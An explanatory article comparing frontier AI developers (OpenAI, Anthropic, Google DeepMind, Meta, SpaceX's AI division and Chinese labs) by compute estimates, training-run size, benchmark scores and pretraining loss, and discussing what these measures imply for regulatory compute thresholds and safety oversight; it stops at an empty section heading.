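# Comparing frontier AI developers by compute, releases and benchmarks, and what their concentration means for safety oversight

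## Which companies count as frontier AI developers, and how are they compared?

Frontier AI developers, often called labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can write code, summarize a contract and answer a chemistry question, whereas older AI systems did a single job. Only a few companies work at this level, and most of them are American. Researchers compare them by computing power, training run size, model releases and test scores. Lawmakers use some of the same figures to decide which companies' safety practices need oversight (checks by governments, auditors or independent evaluators), so a misleading ranking can put the wrong companies under supervision.

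### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it.

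Developers train AI models in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they make this raw model useful by training it further on chosen examples and by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

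For a language model, the average error in predicting text goes by the name of loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, treats pretraining loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, and points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, one of the companies in question.)

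Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Inference also uses computing power, and lately it has used more because "reasoning" systems generate a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. The public usually uses a model combined with other software. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A developer can also keep a model for its own staff to use or test, and outsiders may know little about such internal models.

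"Compute" means computing power. It can refer to a stock of chips, which analysts often measure in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Compute can also refer to the number of calculations that go into a task, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into producing it, and 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

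Developers rarely publish that total. Epoch AI, a research group whose database covers more than 3,000 models, works it out from a model's design and training data, or from the chips and how long they ran. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how the chip method goes. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that put the training run at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second. Chips in a big training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they averaged a third of that speed over 95 days:

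25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 1/3 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's researchers used the same figure for GPT-4 in 2023. The calculation depends on a leak and on an assumption about how much of the chips' capacity was used.

More compute has tended to produce more capable models because it lets developers train larger networks, which can represent more patterns, on more text, which supplies more patterns to learn. As developers scaled up, the gains were so regular that researchers began to speak of scaling laws. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, until GPT-5 in 2025, which used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI still calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capability, but the *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training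 and from extra compute at the time of use.

Researchers can compare models more directly by scoring them all on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and SWE-bench Verified tests programming. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single estimated score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in real work, partly because test questions can leak into the training data.

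An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than a closed model's.

### The companies

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five developers as the largest at the frontier, all of them American:

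- OpenAI makes the GPT models and set off the current boom with ChatGPT in 2022.
- Anthropic makes Claude. It dates from 2021, and many of its early staff came from OpenAI. It joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock market debut in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).
- Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, which had run with a good deal of independence, with its in-house lab Google Brain.
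- Meta, the owner of Facebook, does its frontier work in a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- SpaceX's AI division makes Grok. It was formerly xAI, a separate company that Elon Musk founded in 2023.

High costs limit the number of frontier AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In May 2026, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, published on the commentary site Second Thoughts, put the cost at multiple billions and counted only five companies that had been able to spend that much.

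The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek; Alibaba, a large e-commerce and cloud computing company that makes the Qwen models; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; and Z.ai, which makes GLM. All four have released major models with open weights. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

Many other companies train large language models, including Tencent in China, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Whether they count as frontier developers depends on the definition of "frontier".

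### Three definitions of "frontier"

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it came out. This threshold rises automatically as developers train bigger models, which is an advantage over a fixed number. The choice of ten is a convention, and an earlier version of Epoch AI's page used the top five. The ranking also depends on uncertain compute estimates. Epoch AI labels its records "Confident" if they should be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. Errors that large could easily reverse the order of the models in eighth and fifteenth place.

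Lawmakers have preferred a compute threshold, a fixed amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. A company can check whether a training run will exceed the threshold before the run begins. But a fixed threshold covers more models as the industry grows. GPT-4 was the first model to reach 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above that line, with about two new ones a month during 2024.

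The remaining approach defines the frontier by capability, without a numerical threshold. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the University of Cambridge, explicitly declines to set thresholds for parameters or training compute. Its broad definition includes models at the frontier of a specialized field, as well as robots and software agents built on frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) limits the term to general-purpose models "at or near the state of the art". Neither definition specifies how close to the frontier a model must be, so someone has to judge, probably using benchmark scores.

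GPT-4 would have passed all three tests in 2023. It is still above 10^25 FLOP and still counts as a frontier model under Epoch AI's definition, which depends on rank at release, but its capabilities fell behind the frontier long ago. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models are frontier models by capability but fall below California's compute threshold.

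In the ordinary sense, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The other two definitions are attempts to replace capability with something easier to count.

### An early ranking of companies

Researchers used to rank AI companies mostly by their papers. *A Bibliographic Study on Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) put Microsoft first by number of publications, ahead of Google, Facebook and IBM. OpenAI was not among the five companies it named as leading players, although OpenAI released GPT-4 that year.

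In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) made one of the first systematic rankings of AI companies to combine publication data with other evidence. They took 66,175 AI publications from 2010 to June 2023 from OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly work, and estimates of training compute from Epoch's own database. They also built a third dataset that traced the origins of the techniques behind large language models. They compared companies on four main measures: citations, the number of distinct authors, the largest training run, and how often the biggest language models had adopted the company's innovations.

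Google and Microsoft led on total publications and citations, but the ranking was different for citations per author. OpenAI had 163 papers in the data, the fewest of the 23 companies in the final comparison, but it received about 96 citations per author per year, compared with 47 for DeepMind and 26 for Microsoft. Meta also did well on this measure.

OpenAI held the record for training compute with GPT-4, ahead of Google's PaLM 2, which used an estimated 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Google's labs had led for much of the 2010s, and the compute used in their largest announced run had grown about ten-million-fold in 11 years. Meta never caught up with the frontier, and its smallest gap was sixfold, in May 2022.

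To measure innovation, Cottier and colleagues took 26 techniques that had come at least partly from industry, such as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They checked which of these the ten largest publicly documented language models had used. Techniques from Google (not counting DeepMind) had been adopted 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. They concluded that Google, OpenAI and Meta stood out across the measures, though Meta stood out more for its research than for the size of its training runs.

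Anthropic was too young for the publication measures, but its Claude 2 had the third largest training run known at the time, at an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Among the Chinese companies, Huawei came fourth and Tencent sixth by number of papers, but both were well behind Google and Microsoft in citations per author. The computer vision company SenseTime was the exception, with 37 citations per author. Cottier and colleagues suggested a possible talent gap, but warned that much Chinese research appears in places OpenAlex does not cover. Their appendix also shows that Tencent rose from under 10 citations per author in 2010–2016 to more than 30 in 2017–2023, about level with Microsoft.

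Google's lead in innovations was large enough to withstand most objections, but second place depended on a single entry. Removing "prompting for in-context learning" (showing a model examples inside the request) would make OpenAI and Meta trade places. The innovation count also had to leave out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because their developers had said too little about how they built them. OpenAlex, the source of the publication data, had missed about half of OpenAI's papers, and adding them cut the company's citations per author from 163 to 96.

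In hindsight, the bigger problem is that five of the nine developers introduced above (Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai) are not among the 23 companies. Three of those five only started in 2023, so no method could have ranked them, but a measure that adds up 13 years of papers will always be slow to reflect newcomers. Paper counts have since become an even weaker guide. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University led the publication counts for language models, but universities can't afford frontier training runs on their own.

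Analysts now mostly compare developers by chips, model releases, benchmark scores and business figures such as revenue, funding and staff. The newest candidate measure is pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a basis for common safety limits. OpenAI then published the losses for its own models in November 2026, and Anthropic did the same in December.

| Kind of metric | Examples | What it captures | What it can miss |
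|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips in use, training compute, funding, staff | The resources a developer has or spends | How efficiently the developer uses them |
| Outputs | Papers, adopted innovations, released models | What a developer makes public | Internal models and unpublished methods |
| Results | Benchmark scores, pretraining loss, revenue | How well the models perform or sell | Performance in real work; for loss, all of post-training |

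## Which developers have the most computing power?

OpenAI probably had more computing power than any other frontier developer at the end of 2025, though Google DeepMind was close enough that it may have had more. Outsiders can't be certain because the companies rarely say exactly which chips they have. The best public figures, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover the compute that each of the five big American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, whoever owned the chips.

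| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI division (then xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's methodology page puts SpaceX's AI division slightly higher, at 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

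### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI (2026) converts chips to H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit (low-precision) operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

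Peak speed is a crude measure, especially for inference, which also depends on how fast chips can read their memory and pass data to each other. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on the group's separate index, which accounts for these factors, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two fleets with the same H100e total could therefore serve quite different numbers of customers.

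### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in gigawatts of electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures to chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips in roughly the same mix that Nvidia was selling at the time.

An H100 needs about 1,450 watts once its share of the server and other computing equipment is included, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had, on Epoch AI's estimate, about one and a half chips of the H100's generation for every newer one. That mix works out at about 945 H100e per megawatt:

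1,900 megawatts × 945 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.8 million H100e

Several of these inputs are uncertain. OpenAI may have rounded its power figure by up to 50 megawatts either way. Epoch AI also gives a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, in which case the computers drew less, by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7. Chips also take about six weeks to six months to go from sale to operation, which affects how many of the newer ones OpenAI had running by December.

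Epoch AI handles these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo model. A program repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input, from a range the researchers consider plausible, and calculates the chip total. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. For OpenAI, the median is 1.74 million, slightly below the hand calculation, partly because the full model includes some older, less efficient A100s. The interval reflects the researchers' judgment about each input, so it can't account for mistakes they didn't think of.

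Spending provides a check on the estimates based on power. Dividing a developer's annual cloud bill by the hourly price of an H100e and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the size of the fleet it could rent. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, this gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate from power. The two estimates for a year earlier are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

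### The other four developers

The main input for estimating Anthropic's computing power is a leaked memo from its competitor OpenAI, described by Tangermann in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. In the memo, OpenAI credited Anthropic with 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and boasted that its own lead was widening. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts for Anthropic. Assuming that about half the power went to Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest, it estimates 1.19 million H100e.

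Other evidence on Anthropic is mixed. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, alone held about 470,000 H100e, which makes a total above a million easy to believe. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Perhaps Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

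Google has the opposite problem. Outsiders know roughly how many chips it owns but not how many its AI lab gets to use. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100e and estimates that 69% were up and running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies but also runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall:

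5.0 million × 69% × 46% ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Many of Meta's chips run the recommender systems that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assumes that the frontier lab got between 33% and 80% of Meta's working chips, and calls this range "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

The chips of SpaceX's AI division are the easiest to count. Nearly all of them were in two data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and company statements and satellite images show what was there. The main uncertainty is whether part of a new cluster was already running on December 31.

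### Which places in the ranking hold up

The ranking is more certain at the bottom than at the top. SpaceX's AI division had less computing power than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, since its whole interval lies below theirs and overlaps only with Meta's.

Even when two developers' intervals overlap, one can still be more likely to have more computing power. Treating each interval as a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios) and assuming that the errors are independent gives rough odds. On those assumptions, OpenAI has about a 60% chance of being ahead of Google DeepMind, 90% of being ahead of Anthropic and 95% of being ahead of Meta. Google DeepMind is ahead of Anthropic in roughly four cases out of five, and Anthropic is ahead of Meta in roughly two out of three.

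The errors are not fully independent. For instance, the OpenAI and Anthropic estimates use the same figures for Nvidia's chips, so a mistake there would move both in the same direction. Epoch AI is more confident about one pair than this calculation supports, saying Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI". It has some reason for that confidence, because OpenAI also raised about 50% more money in 2025. But the estimates are weak evidence for the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or of Anthropic and Meta.

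### Owning, renting and using

A ranking of chip owners looks very different. The figures below, also for the end of 2025, are estimates from Epoch AI's models. Those for Google and Meta include chips that were not yet running.

| Company | Owned (H100e) | Rented from others (H100e) | Used for frontier AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5.0 million | None counted | 1.58 million |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | About 0.1 million | 1.0 million |
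| SpaceX's AI division (then xAI) | About 0.55 million | Under 0.1 million | 0.62 million |
| OpenAI | Very little | About 1.7 million | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | Very little | About 1.2 million | 1.19 million |

Google owns by far the most computing power, OpenAI rents the most, and the two use nearly the same amount. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out, but Meta's frontier lab probably had much less to work with than OpenAI did. A regulator relying on a register of chip owners would largely miss OpenAI and Anthropic.

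The developer using a data center can also change quickly, even when the owner doesn't. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The deal has since grown. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027, which means that much of this compute could change users again.

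SpaceX had around 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it kept about 1.1 million of that for its own AI work. Google, which owns the most AI chips in the world, was due to start renting a further 280,000 or so from SpaceX in October, for $920 million a month. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) compares SpaceX's AI business to a cloud provider's, because most of its AI income now comes from renting out data centers.

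Some new chips belong to none of these companies. Anthropic has leased more than a gigawatt of Google-designed chips from a company that exists only to buy them. That company is using $34.5 billion of borrowed money, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Other companies created for this purpose are building the data centers. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the chip lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying, and Google backs part of the rent on the buildings. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) describes Anthropic's shift toward running its own chips in rented buildings as a way to control costs, since cloud capacity is so scarce.

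Even the compute a developer uses is hard to define exactly. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI leaves these chips out, though including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. Amazon and Google do the same with Claude, but Anthropic pays for that compute and Epoch AI counts it.

### Spending and capacity in late 2026

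Epoch AI has not published H100e totals for the five at the end of 2026, so spending is the best recent guide to their computing power. In November, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

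Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025. If each company's spending kept growing at its current rate, Anthropic would catch up in about three years. It may get there sooner, since its third-quarter spending was already at an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

A large part of Anthropic's compute bill went to SpaceX. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg source to identify Anthropic as the customer. That is about $5 billion, or roughly half of Anthropic's compute bill if both companies booked the payments in the same quarter.

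But a fourfold rise in spending doesn't necessarily buy four times as many chips. Computing power usually gets cheaper, and over 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's H100e total grew faster than its power use. In 2026, however, a shortage has raised prices. By May the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight* quotes Elon Musk saying in October that old H100s now rent for more than they did when new. Anthropic also warns in its filing that short-term capacity tends to cost more per unit.

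Power figures are more up to date. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts on September 30. That is nearly as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but it includes whatever SpaceX rents to Anthropic and other customers. SpaceX expects to reach about 3 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026). Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by then.

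Announcements often count contracted capacity together with working capacity. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States years early, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that 3 of those gigawatts were contracted in the previous 90 days. OpenAI had been running 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so most of the 10 can't have been in operation.

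Spending plans are an even rougher guide to computing power. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) found that OpenAI's projected compute spending through 2030 had risen by 43% in five months, though the later figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure. Tom's Hardware puts the total for the deals in Anthropic's filing at roughly $800 billion through 2036, but some of those deals are minimum commitments, while others are upper limits or estimates.

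### Research or customers?

The totals don't separate compute for research and training from compute for inference. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, which left around 900,000 H100e for research and development. Anthropic devotes a much larger share of its compute to research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on compute, of which at most 27% went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and its own staff's use of Claude.

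If Anthropic had divided its fleet the same way at the end of 2025, it would have had nearly 800,000 H100e for research, only about 100,000 fewer than OpenAI, although OpenAI's total was 550,000 larger. The comparison is rough because it applies a 2026 spending split to a 2025 chip count, and Anthropic's research share was lower in early 2025. Still, the two were probably much closer in their capacity to develop new models than in total computing power. Google DeepMind may have had about a million H100e for research, but Epoch AI infers this from a broad line in Google's accounts that also includes legal costs and philanthropy.

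Developers can also change how they divide their compute. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't say how it divides it. Musk said in October that SpaceX had tried to move inference to outside providers to free its own chips for training, but had found nothing available to rent. For safety oversight, a large total therefore shows that a developer could put a lot of compute into a new model, but not that it is doing so. Even the research share is a poor guide to the size of any one model, since Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

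## Does a larger training run mean a more advanced developer?

A larger training run does not reliably mean a more advanced developer. Grok 4 had one of the largest training runs that Epoch AI has estimated, yet it comes from SpaceX's AI division, which had the fewest chips of the five big American developers at the end of 2025. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with roughly an eighth of the compute. The strength of such comparisons depends on the source of the compute figures, some of which are guesses based on the models' own test scores.

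### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, the estimate takes one line of arithmetic. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. So:

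training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25.

The formula assumes a dense model, one that uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network, so only the active parameters count. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. It was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 235 billion parameters would make the estimate more than ten times too high.

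When the developer hasn't published those numbers, analysts can count chips instead:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. This method produced the GPT-4 figure of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The leak behind that figure also put utilization at about 32% to 36%, so the total could be anywhere from 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP (90 days at 32%) to 2.4 × 10^25 (100 days at 36%). Without such a leak, analysts have to assume a value. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30% to 50%, and the estimate differs by a factor of about 1.7 between the two ends of that range. The estimate also depends on the number format. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about which the developer used will double or halve the result.

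Sometimes the only clue to a model's training compute is its cost. In a 2025 correction that Willison (2025) republished, Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. Epoch AI used comments like these to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, about a ninefold difference.

The last resort is to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that would match an undocumented model's score on each benchmark and takes the median. When Epoch AI tested the method on held-out models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

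An error like that should be expected for an efficient developer, because a company that gets more capability out of each FLOP looks as if it had used more FLOP. A compute ranking that includes such estimates is also partly circular, so it can't serve as evidence that compute produces high scores. Epoch AI based its mid-2025 compute figures for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on benchmarks. It gave no number for GPT-4.1, but judged that the model was above 10^25 FLOP because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

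Outsiders need these workarounds more than they used to. The start-up Inflection disclosed the training compute of Inflection-2 when it announced the model. Epoch AI's table of capability scores has no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark, all released in 2026. It does have figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, whose weights are open. The mid-2025 list included a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, but the later table has no figure for it. A ranking by training compute therefore has its biggest gaps among the leading American models.

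### Compute against capability

Readers can use the same table to compare compute with capability for the models that have compute estimates. The last column gives each model's ECI score and confidence interval.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 (145–154) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 (147–156) |
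| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142 (139–147) |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144 (140–160) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 150 (147–157) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 (145–155) |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 141 (135–147) |

Models trained with more compute don't always score higher in the table. Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did at least as well nine months later. The ECI intervals overlap, so the table isn't proof that GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro was better than Grok 4, but Grok 4 has no visible lead despite its extra compute.

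Compute looks more useful for comparing models that one developer released at about the same time. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same month. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much compute and scored 9 points higher.

Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the compute estimates. If we treat Epoch AI's margins (a factor of 30 for "Speculative", 10 for "Likely") as 90% ranges with independent lognormal errors, the chance that Grok 4 used more compute than GPT-5 is about 75%, and the chance that it used more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about 94%. Epoch AI had better evidence for the earlier Grok-3, whose compute it estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP from hardware, training time and company statements, so a far smaller training run for Grok 4 is unlikely.

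GPT-5 is harder to place. Epoch AI concluded that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but the mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below the later table's figure for GPT-5.

### Where the rest of the capability comes from

One source is algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over the nine and a half months between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 4. The two models differ by a factor of about 50, which leaves a factor of about 12 unexplained.

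Efficiency may improve faster when developers are matching a capability that someone else has already reached. The LessWrong forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a rate of about 60-fold a year, which would account for a factor of 25 over the same period and leave only a factor of 2. A reader objected that this is too high, because newer models are more likely to have trained for the tests or on leaked test questions. The author accepted both points but was less sure about a third, that newer models have more reasoning training. The author was inclined to count that as ordinary algorithmic progress, but conceded that such models may be using extra compute when they run in place of compute in training.

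An average rate also hides differences between developers, because some techniques work better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. Switching to the Transformer was equivalent to using about 6 times as much compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as much at 10^17. By extrapolation, it was equivalent to about 91 times as much at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. A developer with larger training runs can therefore gain more from the same published idea.

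Reinforcement learning is another source, and the usual formula leaves it out if the token count covers only pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, reports that GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, meaning better pretraining, but scored only 137.

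Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's model loss figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Capabilities improved faster during those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and its models' loss fell steeply in 2026. The company credits most of that drop to long-term research and compute investments, so pretraining still matters.

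A developer can also borrow capability from a stronger model by distillation, which means training on that model's outputs. The new model's FLOP count excludes the compute used for the stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the term "drafting" instead, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers can adopt efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, or buy the same reinforcement learning tasks later for less. These methods could help explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score, though the table doesn't show how much. American developers can also distill from their own larger models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied that a larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

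Finally, a model can do better by computing for longer on each question. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps, greatly increases what the model can do, although, as Pachocki points out in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, it doesn't reduce pretraining loss. Using still more compute per answer seems to add less. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which do this, score between 0.5 and 2.7 points above the standard versions.

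### Anthropic's disclosure

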